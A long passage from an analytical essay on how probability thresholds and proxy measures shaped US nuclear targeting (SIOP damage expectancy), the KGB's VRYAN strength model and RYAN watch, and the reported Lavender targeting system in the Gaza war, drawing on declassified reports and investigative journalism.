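If that is too low, planners can assign more weapons to the same target. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Targeting Terms for Engineers and Scientists* introduces its readers to methods for compounding the damage in this way. If the weapons succeed or fail independently, and each has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n weapons succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.6 this gives:

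| Weapons per target | Damage expectancy | Gain from the last weapon | Extra weapons per extra target destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0 points | 1.7 |
| 2 | 84.0% | 24.0 points | 4.2 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 9.6 points | 10.4 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 3.8 points | 26.0 |

A planner who must reach 90% needs three weapons, although the third adds less than 10 points. At 95% the planner needs four.

The number of weapons needed depends heavily on the required percentage. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, visited the planners in Nebraska. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, told him that lowering the requirement from 90% to 70% would halve the force needed, and raising it to 99% would double it. The formula gives nearly the same results. Ignoring rounding, the number of weapons needed for a required probability T is ln(1 − T)/ln(1 − p), so going from 90% to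 70% multiplies the force by 0.52 and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by exactly 2, whatever each weapon's chance p of destroying the target.

### What the first plans required

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the first attempt to combine the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army in one attack. Eisenhower had asked for a more modest plan. In November 1958, after a briefing on a war in which the United States hit every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, he said there was a limit to the devastation people could endure. He wanted planners to find the targets whose destruction would "most economically paralyze the Soviet nation." The study that followed recommended an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets. Eisenhower accepted the recommendation in February 1960, though he was worried about the scale of the destruction.

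A joint staff wrote the plan at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, also directed this staff. Censors removed much of the staff's guidance before releasing it, but Burr reconstructs the probable requirements from a draft:

- a 90% probability of severe damage to nuclear forces
- a 90% probability of moderate damage to military and government control centres
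- a 90% probability of destroying half the industrial floor space in urban-industrial targets.

The guidance also required at least a 75% chance that the weapons needed for each target would reach the point of release. Planners went well above this minimum. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) gives an average of 85%, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's chief, complained that it was 97% for 202 aim points. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites similar evidence from the historian David Rosenberg.

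SIOP-62 took effect in April 1961, and SIOP-63 replaced it in August 1962. McNamara wanted the president to have more choices, and SIOP-63 offered five attack options, some of which spared cities. The damage requirement stayed high. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, prescribed a 90% expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites, submarine bases, nuclear stores and some control centres. They also wanted enough weapons set aside to do "significant damage" to 70% of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities.

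Planners could go below 90% if they ran short of weapons and above it if they had enough. The Joint Chiefs told them to use the available forces to achieve the plan's objectives as fully as possible, so the guidance didn't require them to stop once a target had reached 90%.

### From 90% to overkill

At full strength, SIOP-62 would have used about three weapons per target on average, although some would have cleared a path through air defences. In the example above, three weapons with a 0.6 chance each would have a 65% chance of destroying the target at least twice over. McNamara saw the same problem at his briefing. If planners aimed four weapons at one point so that at least one would get there, several were likely to land, and he expected "fantastic" levels of fallout. Burr reports that planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area under SIOP-63.

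The definition of damage added to the excess. When McNamara asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, they answered three 80-kiloton weapons. A single 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed Nagasaki. Burke pointed out that the damage to facilities at Hiroshima would not have met the criteria, even though those facilities never worked again. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, visited SAC headquarters in November 1960 and reported that the criteria and procedures could lead to overkill and unjustified demands for more forces.

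Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) gave the first detailed history of this planning. Rosenberg and the writer Fred Kaplan had taken notes from Burke's files in 1981, shortly before the Navy closed them again. In Rosenberg's account, SAC became too powerful for the other services to restrain. Intelligence estimates kept adding targets, and the longer list supported requests for more weapons. He writes that Eisenhower came to think the plan might be "an engine generating escalating force requirements."

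It is harder to say how much the 90% rule itself increased the number of weapons. Burke and General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, objected that SIOP-62 was a "capabilities plan", which found a use for every weapon the services supplied. If so, the rule had little effect on the number of weapons in that year's plan, because the planners would have used them all anyway. It mattered more for the next budget, when a shortfall from 90% was a reason to buy more. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy from 1961 to 1963, later said that overkill built up SAC's prestige and created the need for more forces and a larger budget. Johnson knew the process from the inside, though his own service, the Navy, had lost the argument with SAC.

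Anyone who wanted more weapons had a reason to argue that each one was less likely to destroy its target. If the single-weapon chance in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.5, three weapons give only 87.5%, and the target needs a fourth. The SAC history records several such disputes over SIOP-63. SAC's representative wanted planners to assume that 5% of missile warheads would be duds, where a committee had proposed 2.7%. He also wanted to deduct 1% for unknown hazards for every 100 nautical miles of low-level flight. Power rejected both proposals, but he accepted a 5% dud rate for bombs when the committee had recommended 2%. SAC's representative took the opposite side on weapons lost before launch, arguing for no deduction. The record shows that officers could change the calculated probability by arguing over the assumptions, but not that SAC consistently changed it in its own favour.

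### Deaths, fallout and empty bases

Damage expectancy didn't include the number of people an attack would kill. Burr reports Kaplan's figures, according to which planners expected the forces on alert to kill 175 million Russians and Chinese, and the full force to kill 285 million. Unredacted gives another estimate, of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths. The planners had such estimates, but no death toll could lower a target's damage expectancy or remove a weapon from the plan. They also scored a weapon that missed its target as zero, although, as Burke put it, "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese."

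Adding deaths to the calculation would not necessarily have restrained anyone. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (2018) describes a 1964 review in which the Joint Chiefs' staff raised the possibility of using population loss as the "primary yardstick" of success in destroying enemy society. Under that yardstick, the deaths that critics saw as a harm would have counted as an achievement.

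The Joint Chiefs did limit fallout by setting maximum radiation doses for friendly and neutral countries and Soviet satellite states around the edges of the Soviet Union and China. The SIOP-63 planners reduced the size of some weapons and raised the height at which they would explode, but the predicted fallout still exceeded the limits under some conditions. Their calculation also left out fallout from Soviet weapons. Burr thinks the damage requirement may have taken priority over the fallout limits, but the details remain secret.

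A high probability of destroying a base could also be worth very little, because the calculation gave full credit for destroying an airfield even if it was empty. SIOP-62 sent weapons to the same targets whether the United States struck first or retaliated. After a Soviet attack, many of the Soviet bombers and missiles would already have left, and Burke objected to striking "empty bases and missile sites."

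China was on the target list whether or not it was fighting. In Kaplan's account, based on interviews, General David Shoup of the Marine Corps asked whether the plan could leave China out. Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan." SIOP-62 did allow for exempting a country, but Shoup thought the provisions were too weak. SIOP-63 included explicit options to withhold attacks on China and the Soviet satellite states.

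### Why planners counted blast and not fire

The planners' figure for the probability of damage covered only blast. Stanford historian Lynn Eden explains why in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), and *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) presents her account alongside the official documents. Air Force analysts had studied blast since the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, and by the early 1950s they could predict its effects on buildings quite accurately. They knew that nuclear explosions start huge fires but thought the fires depended on too many factors to predict. Their research then reinforced this focus on blast. Before a well-known test in 1953, for example, officials made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast damage more easily.

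Eden argues that, on a very conservative estimate, mass fires double the damage that modern nuclear weapons cause. Leaving fire out of the calculation raises the number of weapons required, because each weapon appears less effective than it is. If counting fire raised the chance of sufficient damage in the earlier example from 0.78 to 0.95, the single-weapon probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.73. Two weapons would then give 93%, and the planner would no longer need the third. Thomas Gates, McNamara's predecessor, made the same complaint through an aide in November 1960, as did Burke and Kistiakowsky.

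The planning staff replied in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur", and gave Nagasaki as a city that had not had one. Eden disputes the example, citing the physicist Theodore Postol, who thinks the valley at Nagasaki acted like a fireplace. But even if the planners were right that fire was unpredictable, they could reasonably ignore it only when they needed to be sure of destroying a target such as a factory. Leaving fire out of an estimate of how many people will die makes the attack look less deadly than it is.

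In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small argued that analysts could predict fire damage as reliably as blast damage. Brode and his colleagues later developed a method that war planners could have used. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, then the planning staff's deputy director, ended the research in the early 1990s. "Fire is gravy", he told Eden, meaning that fire only made things worse for the enemy and nobody needed to measure it.

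### The planners' defence

Planners defended the high requirements mainly by citing uncertainty. Power admitted that nobody could prove some of the factors in the calculation right or wrong, and thought it better to be pessimistic about American capability. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs until 1960, held that winning a general war was so important that any error "should be on the safe side." Even Kistiakowsky considered SIOP-62 the best plan anyone could expect in the circumstances and recommended putting it into effect.

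Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, finds enormous variation in estimates of how well an attack on missile silos would work, partly because nobody knew how reliable or accurate missiles would be when hundreds flew at once. Assigning extra weapons to a target only helps against independent failures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared design fault disables every missile of one type, and that otherwise each has a two-thirds chance of destroying its target. Each missile then has a 60% chance overall. Three of them have an 87% chance of destroying the target, compared with 93.6% if their failures were independent, and no number of them can reach 90%. Burr reports that planners often assigned several weapons of the same type to one target, which left the attack exposed to this kind of fault.

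Planners also argued from deterrence. The argument in a regular Pentagon briefing during the Johnson years was that an American counterstrike would throw the Soviet Union "back into the Stone Age", so its leaders, being sane, would never attack. This is a good reason to make retaliation certain, but it doesn't explain why planners needed a 90% chance of destroying each of a thousand targets. McNamara's own standard for deterrence, which he called assured destruction, was a force that could survive an attack and still destroy, for example, 30% of the Soviet population, half of its industry and 150 cities. The National Security Archive has also published documents on "finite deterrence", a proposal of 1960 and 1961 for much smaller forces. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a September memorandum, summarises a more aggressive alternative by the White House adviser Carl Kaysen, who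 suggested replacing the opening attack of SIOP-62 with a small surprise strike on the forces that could reach the United States.

Leitenberg describes the later form of the dispute. Paul Nitze, a longtime government strategist, feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles with a small part of its own force. He thought an American president would then hesitate to retaliate, because the remaining Soviet missiles could still destroy American cities. In his view, the United States therefore needed to be able to destroy military targets as well as cities. McGeorge Bundy, Richard Garwin and others replied that no Soviet leader could count on such restraint, so the certainty of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. Both sides of the dispute would have predicted that the forces that existed would prevent nuclear war, so the absence of one does not show which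 side was right.

### Later revisions and the present rule

The guidance for SIOP-64 raised the figure to 95% for the highest-priority nuclear targets and kept 90% for the rest. In their 1964 review, the Joint Chiefs' staff conceded that such high numbers might not be consistent with an "economical weight of effort" and asked for more specific instructions. McNamara later admitted he never changed the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives, though he believed he and the president could have improvised a smaller attack. In 1969 the smallest option still used about 1,750 weapons. The scale of the plan appalled President Nixon, who asked for limited options. These became available in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

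Kristensen, Norris and Oelrich (2009), in *From Counterforce to Minimal Deterrence*, estimated that the American stockpile shrank from more than 32,000 warheads in 1966 to about 5,200 in 2009. They found that the basic planning principles had changed much less, and that the government still justified the size of the arsenal partly by the need to destroy military targets "with high confidence." General Lee Butler, who commanded SAC at the end of the Cold War, tried to cut the target lists, but the National Security Archive notes that, because of secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether his reforms lasted.

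In 2013 the Obama administration told planners to minimise harm to civilians and not to target them intentionally. Lewis and Sagan (2016), in *The Nuclear Necessity Principle*, doubt that this changed the plans much. They argue that once lawyers have accepted a target as military, planners can treat the number of weapons as the output of a formula for meeting the damage criteria. They propose that the president promise not to use a nuclear weapon on any target that a conventional weapon could destroy "with reasonable probability of success." The government has never declassified a SIOP, and none of these accounts gives the probability that current plans require.

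### A bad proxy or a bad aim

The Air Force wanted to destroy the enemy's will and ability to wage war, so from its point of view damage expectancy was close to the aim itself, and the excess was at worst wasteful. But the Joint Chiefs' objectives for SIOP-63 also included limiting damage to the United States and its allies and ending the war on good terms. The rule did not distinguish between a base full of bombers, where a third weapon might have saved an American city, and an empty base, where it would only have added fallout. In September 1963 General Leon Johnson, who had studied the likely results of a nuclear war, told President Kennedy that if one broke out, nothing the United States did could avoid unacceptable damage at home.

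SIOP-62 would still have ignored deaths and given full credit for bombing empty airfields even if every probability in the plan had been exactly right. These faults came from the instructions, so the case is mainly one of an aim wrongly stated from the start. Eisenhower had described a more limited aim in 1958, but he approved guidance that left it out. When planners pursued the narrower goal as hard as their weapons allowed, they sacrificed what it omitted, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about features missing from a proxy.

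Goodhart's law fits the growth of the arsenal better. A fixed requirement gave SAC an incentive to add targets and to assume its weapons were poor, and both strengthened the case for a larger force without making the country safer. The evidence that SAC acted on this incentive is suggestive, but it comes largely from SAC's rivals.

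## The Soviet computer model of the risk of an American first strike

From 1979, the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, relied partly on a computer model to judge whether the United States was likely to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Most of the public detail about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House. The Board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government declassified the report in 2015, but censors removed the sources for many of its claims about the model.

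### What the score measured

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to track what Soviet officials called the correlation of forces, the balance of economic, military and political power between the two sides. The KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

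The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | Reported meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The result calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

These figures are not probabilities. A score of 45 did not mean a 55% chance of attack, or any other particular chance. To get from strength to risk, KGB analysts assumed that if the United States ever gained decisive overall superiority, it might be inclined to attack. If S is the score, their assumption was that

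$$P(\text{attack}) = g(S),$$

where g rises as S falls. All 40,000 elements went into estimating S. The shape of g, including the points at which danger began and became critical, was a matter of expert opinion.

Nobody could estimate g from past cases, because the United States had never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The history counted against the assumption, since the American lead in nuclear weapons was far greater in the late 1940s and the 1950s than in 1984, yet no attack came. But Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA's history centre, finds that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced how Soviet officials saw the threat. Even KGB specialists who thought their chairman, Yuri Andropov, too alarmist reportedly agreed that a much stronger United States might strike.

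Relative strength is also a poor measure of how tempting an attack would be. The model always scored the United States at 100, so the Soviet score would fall whenever American power grew faster, even if Soviet forces could retaliate as well as before. The Board cites American simulations, meant to approximate the model, in which Soviet forces caught by surprise could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The Board presents this as a sign of how vulnerable the Soviet Union would have looked, but those roughly 1,500 warheads would amount to ten for each of 150 cities, the number of cities in McNamara's standard for assured destruction. The Soviet Union would still have been very dangerous to attack, whatever its score.

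### What a score below 40 would have meant

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would warn the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board also reports a claim, whose source is redacted, that the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score, and the model apparently had no link to military plans. The evidence that a score below 40 would prompt a warning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would prompt an attack.

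Only a very high probability of attack could have justified a pre-emptive strike, even on a purely selfish calculation. Suppose that the Soviet Union would lose 80 units by striking first, because the Americans would retaliate, and 100 by being struck first. It would lose the 80 whatever the Americans had intended, while its expected loss from waiting would be 100 times the probability of an attack. Striking first would therefore bring the smaller expected loss only if that probability was above 80%, and no measure of relative strength could establish a probability that high. The strike would also have started the war that the model was supposed to warn of, which would make the score an extreme case of performative prediction.

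It is unclear how much the leaders relied on the score. The Board suspects that it appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers. The timing suggests its influence was limited. If their fear had depended mainly on the score, they should have been close to panic in 1984, the year of the lowest reported score, 45. Yet by the middle of that year KGB officers in London and Moscow sensed that the urgency was fading. Some leaders remained alarmed into the autumn, but by early 1985 the fear of a surprise attack had largely gone.

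### The worldwide watch for signs of attack

In Operation RYAN, Soviet intelligence officers abroad looked for signs that the United States was preparing to attack. The Board calls both this operation and the computer model VRYAN, but the model assessed whether the United States was strong enough to be tempted to strike first. Andropov announced the operation to a closed KGB conference in May 1981. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, also took part in the operation.

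KGB stations received their first instructions that November. In February 1983 Moscow told them the task had become especially urgent. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the KGB expected these to reach Soviet targets in four to six minutes. Some indicators on Moscow's lists were sensible, such as changes in NATO's communications networks. Others were odd, requiring officers to monitor the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings, and to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

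The evidence for these instructions is strong. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later published a collection of the cables with the historian Christopher Andrew. Fischer notes in *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations* that nobody in American, British or Russian intelligence has questioned the cables. Memoirs by other former Soviet officials also fit Gordievsky's account.

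We know how the officers responded to the instructions mainly from their own testimony. None of the political officers who worked on the watch in London believed that an attack was close. Two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, called the exercise a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs, which were published after the Cold War and are quoted by Fischer, but said that such orders were not open to discussion. Wolf and Gordievsky both had reasons to present themselves as having known better. Still, the London station often sent its required reports only after Moscow reminded it, which is consistent with the officers being reluctant.

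The Board describes how trivial news became alarming on its way to Moscow. In March 1984 the London station sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a base in England. Its officers had read about the exercise in a British newspaper, but KGB field reports customarily left out specific sources, so Moscow could not easily tell that the news was public. The same month, a junior officer sent an urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of indicators, and Moscow singled out that report for praise.

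A hypothetical calculation shows how much headquarters can overestimate the risk of an attack if it underestimates how often warning signs appear in ordinary months. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that an attack is coming, and that blood drives and similar signs appear in 90% of the months before an attack but also in 80% of ordinary months. Three reports of such signs, if independent, should raise the estimate only to about 1.4%. If headquarters believes the signs appear in just 10% of ordinary months, the same reports raise its estimate to 88%, even if every report is true. Pressure on officers to find something makes the error worse by making reports more common in peacetime, which is the corruption that Campbell's law describes.

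From February 1983, Moscow asked stations to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. This could have helped, because such reports would show headquarters how often a search found nothing. But officers who believed that Moscow wanted evidence of war preparations had little reason to send many of them.

The later steps are harder to document. According to Fischer, Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, wrote that information from the watch went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. Gordievsky told his British debriefers that London's reports reinforced fears in Moscow, and the Board concludes that a "self-reinforcing cycle" had developed in which fear led to reports that increased it. This is a reasonable inference, but Gordievsky was observing from London, and the Board gives no example of a leader frightened by a particular report.

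It is even less certain whether the reports also lowered the model's score. The Board says that innocuous information entered "the data base", but the passage is about reports from the watch and may not mean the model's database. A student essay, E-International Relations' *Did Oleg Gordievsky's Espionage Hasten the End of the Cold War?*, cites a 1999 book by Pry for the claim that each sighting went into the computer. If so, sceptical officers were unwittingly moving the score closer to the critical threshold, though no outsider knows how much weight a sighting carried.

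The watch can't have started the fear, because Andropov told Wolf in February 1980, more than a year before the watch began, that nuclear war might be a real threat. American forces also gave Soviet leaders real reasons to worry. Fischer describes secret operations that began in February 1981, in which bombers and fighters flew towards Soviet borders at irregular intervals and turned back at the last minute. That summer a fleet of 83 allied ships sailed past Iceland without Soviet surveillance detecting it. Fischer thinks the watch may have been partly a response to such probes, although his evidence is mostly that it followed them.

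### The dispute over Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year it tested new procedures and simulated moving through every stage of alert. In an unusual response, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and commanders suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, recommended not raising American readiness in return. The Board considers his recommendation fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told him what the Soviet alert might mean.

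In May 1984 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that the talk of war was mainly propaganda. An August estimate repeated the judgement almost word for word. The main argument was that a government expecting an attack would have put all its forces on alert, not just selected air units. Propaganda was also a plausible explanation because the Soviet government badly wanted to keep the new missiles out of Western Europe. Fischer adds that most American observers could not imagine their own country starting a nuclear war, and so could not believe that Soviet leaders feared it.

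The Board found several weaknesses in the argument from missing alerts. American intelligence had not seen a Soviet alert of all forces since the Second World War, so the absence of one in 1983 was weak evidence. Where analysts had no information about a unit, they assumed that it had not raised its readiness. A frightened government might also choose a limited alert so that it could be ready without provoking the attack it feared. The May estimate acknowledged that its analysts knew little about how the Politburo made decisions and had not examined in detail how Moscow saw recent NATO exercises.

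William Casey, the director of the CIA, had sent President Reagan a different assessment in June 1984. He pointed out that some of the Soviet measures were expensive. For example, the army had stopped helping with the harvest, and reservists were serving longer. A government that only wants to sound frightened has less reason to take such measures, although the August estimate attributed most of them to long-term military plans.

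Official opinion shifted after Gordievsky's escape to Britain in 1985, but not steadily. An estimate in December 1987 still held that the top Soviet leaders had not, on the whole, believed in a surprise attack in peacetime. A secret annex of February 1988 said that the reports about VRYAN were reliable and that the demand for intelligence came from high-level political concern. It added that the model's results might have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. Few people had access to the annex, and a more widely circulated estimate that December repeated the earlier doubts.

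In 1990 the Board concluded that Able Archer had genuinely worried Soviet leaders, though it found it hard to gauge how much. It warned that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". Fischer agrees that the fear was real but thinks talk of an approaching war was exaggerated, because the superpowers were not in a crisis likely to escalate. Jeremy Azrael of the RAND Corporation had argued in 1986 that the public war scare was a coordinated script for Western audiences.

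The historian Simon Miles goes further in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He uses archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that the watch was far from operational in November 1983 and that the Pact's observers followed Able Archer calmly. The London evidence partly supports him, since the clearest examples of trivial reports and praise from Moscow date from March 1984, four months after the exercise. But stations had been under orders to collect since 1981, and the air force alert is hard to reconcile with complete calm, though it could have been a precaution against an unlikely event. There is good evidence that some Soviet officials were afraid, but much less that anyone came close to ordering a strike.

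### Several explanations, each with a probability and a cost

The Board cared less about which side was right than about how analysts had reached a single confident answer in the 1984 estimates. It proposed that, on questions of national survival, analysts should set out every major explanation and weigh each one by its rough probability, such as "two to one", and by the risk to the United States of rejecting it if it was true. The Board called this comparative risk assessment.

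It suggested three explanations for Soviet behaviour. The probabilities and harms in the table are invented to show how the method works:

| Explanation | Probability | Harm from wrongly rejecting it | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and deception to slow the American build-up | 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A Kremlin power struggle, or an attempt to deflect blame for the economy | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
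| Genuine fear of an American first strike | 0.15 | 100 | 15.0 |

Genuine fear is the least likely explanation here but matters most, because an American government that dismissed it might hold a provocative exercise or move forces in a way that sets off Soviet warnings. The Board wanted policymakers to see both how likely each explanation was and how much it mattered, but did not propose multiplying the two. It conceded that in 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought one of the other explanations more likely.

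One weakness of the method is that anyone can make an unlikely explanation dominate by assigning it a large enough harm. Operation RYAN shows what can happen when an intelligence service organises itself around the worst case. The safeguard is to weigh the harm that the response itself could do as well. If the United States had wrongly believed that Soviet leaders were afraid, it might have toned down an exercise unnecessarily, and the Board thought such a mistake unlikely to increase the risk of war. A Soviet first strike based on a mistaken belief that an attack was coming would have started a nuclear war.

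## Gaza: probability scores for people and limits on expected civilian deaths

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israeli officers reportedly chose targets for air strikes by relying on predictions of how likely a person was to belong to an armed group and how many civilians a strike on him would kill. Much of what the public knows about the first prediction comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine published in April with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war described how they used AI to find targets. The Israeli military denies much of their account.

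### What the six officers described

On 7 October Hamas-led fighters had killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and taken about 250 hostages. In earlier wars, according to the officers, senior commanders were the only people the army bombed in their homes, and someone had to cross-check the evidence on each of them first. Now the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so officers turned to a system called Lavender to find them.

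Lavender learned the features of known members of the armed groups Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, gives examples of useful features for such a machine, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

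People with a high enough rating became potential targets. At the peak, about 37,000 people were on the lists, most of them supposedly junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the machine's results by hand and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers act on the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, only to make sure it was a man, because the armed wings have no women. Tracking software called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when the man entered his family's home, and the air force bombed the home.

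The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) gave a different description in a statement to the Guardian. It said it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

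The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) gives evidence for parts of both accounts. Reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, 16 of whom described databases, including Lavender, that list suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Three officers said that some units treated a listing in Lavender as enough to confirm that a man was a militant. In other units, officers waited until they overheard him talk about his role. The military replied that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

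Two sets of interviews therefore support the claim that some units used Lavender with little checking. The evidence for the rating from 1 to 100 is weaker. The best support outside the six interviews is a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that compares people with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that humans make the final decisions. The army first used that system in 2021, and it may not have been Lavender, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it has any such AI.

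The officers also disagree about how long the bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it stopped after the first week or two, while others said the army approved Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war and widened their use after that. Lavender marked 37,000 people, but nobody outside the army knows how many of them the army attacked.

### How a threshold controls the supply of targets

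B. said that commanders constantly shouted for more targets, and that on days when too few people had a sufficient rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Kingsley writes that targets ran short because the air force used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days. Five officers said the army encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

A threshold should depend on how bad it is to bomb the wrong man compared with leaving a militant alone, and neither harm changes on a day with few targets. In B.'s account, the demand for targets set the threshold instead. The table shows how this can affect the error rate, using entirely invented numbers for a population of one million that includes 30,000 militants.

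| Lowest rating that makes someone a target | People marked | Militants among them | Others among them | Error rate | Error rate among those the last step added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 15% |
| 70 | 30,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 20% | 40% |
| 60 | 50,000 | 28,000 | 22,000 | 44% | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 gives the army two and a half times as many targets and eleven times as many mistakes. Militants are rare in the population, so once the system has flagged the obvious ones, each further reduction adds mostly people who aren't militants. An officer whose superiors count targets would still appear to be doing better with each reduction.

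A random sample checked at a threshold of 80 will correctly show an error rate of about 10%, but that rate doesn't apply at a threshold of 70, where two in five of the people added by the lower threshold are not militants. The army's sample was probably large enough, since with 400 cases chance alone would usually shift the result by only a percentage point or two. The more important question is whether anyone repeated the check each time the threshold changed, and the officers' published accounts mention only one check.

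The error rate may not have stayed at 10%. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) gives prewar American and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members in Hamas's military wing. If 90% of the 37,000 people on the list were militants, that would be 33,300 militants, more than the highest estimate. Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, or the estimates could have been too low. Otherwise, more than 10% of the people on the list at its longest were not militants.

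The army could also lengthen the list by broadening its definition of a militant. B. said that when it did, Lavender began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers, who "don't really endanger soldiers." Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, which made the system more likely to mark civilians who communicate in similar ways. The hand check apparently tested for affiliation with Hamas, which many people have without belonging to its military wing. A check against the wrong label would not have revealed the problem, as with the stroke model that had learned to find frequent users of health care.

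The officers themselves said some of the extra targets mattered little to the war effort. One called the junior fighters "garbage targets." Another said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. An officer who defended the lists argued that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior militant and has to accept some mistakes. That argument supports quick checks, and the army did have a military reason to strike fighters its soldiers would soon face on the ground. But it doesn't explain why the army would bomb a person with a lower rating on a slow day if it wouldn't have bombed him the day before.

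B. also trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago." He could be right, since angry and exhausted analysts make mistakes too. Testing this would require comparing Lavender's error rate with that of human analysts on the same cases, and the army has published neither rate.

Even a correct identification didn't guarantee that a bomb would hit the right man. Gazans often changed phones, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a relative or a stranger. Suppose that 90% of marked people are militants, that 90% of those still have the phone officers are tracking, and that 90% of those are still at home when the bomb falls. A militant would then be at home in only 73% of the strikes. Kingsley reports a strike in November 2023 on a money changer whom officers had last located seven hours earlier. It killed two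 women, but the money changer survived because he had left.

### The American cut-off for civilian deaths

Before an air strike, planners estimate how many civilians it will kill, which armed forces call collateral damage estimation. American commanders fighting the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria compared this estimate with a cut-off. According to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), a cut-off, or "non-combatant value," of zero meant they could hit the target only if there was no chance of killing civilians.

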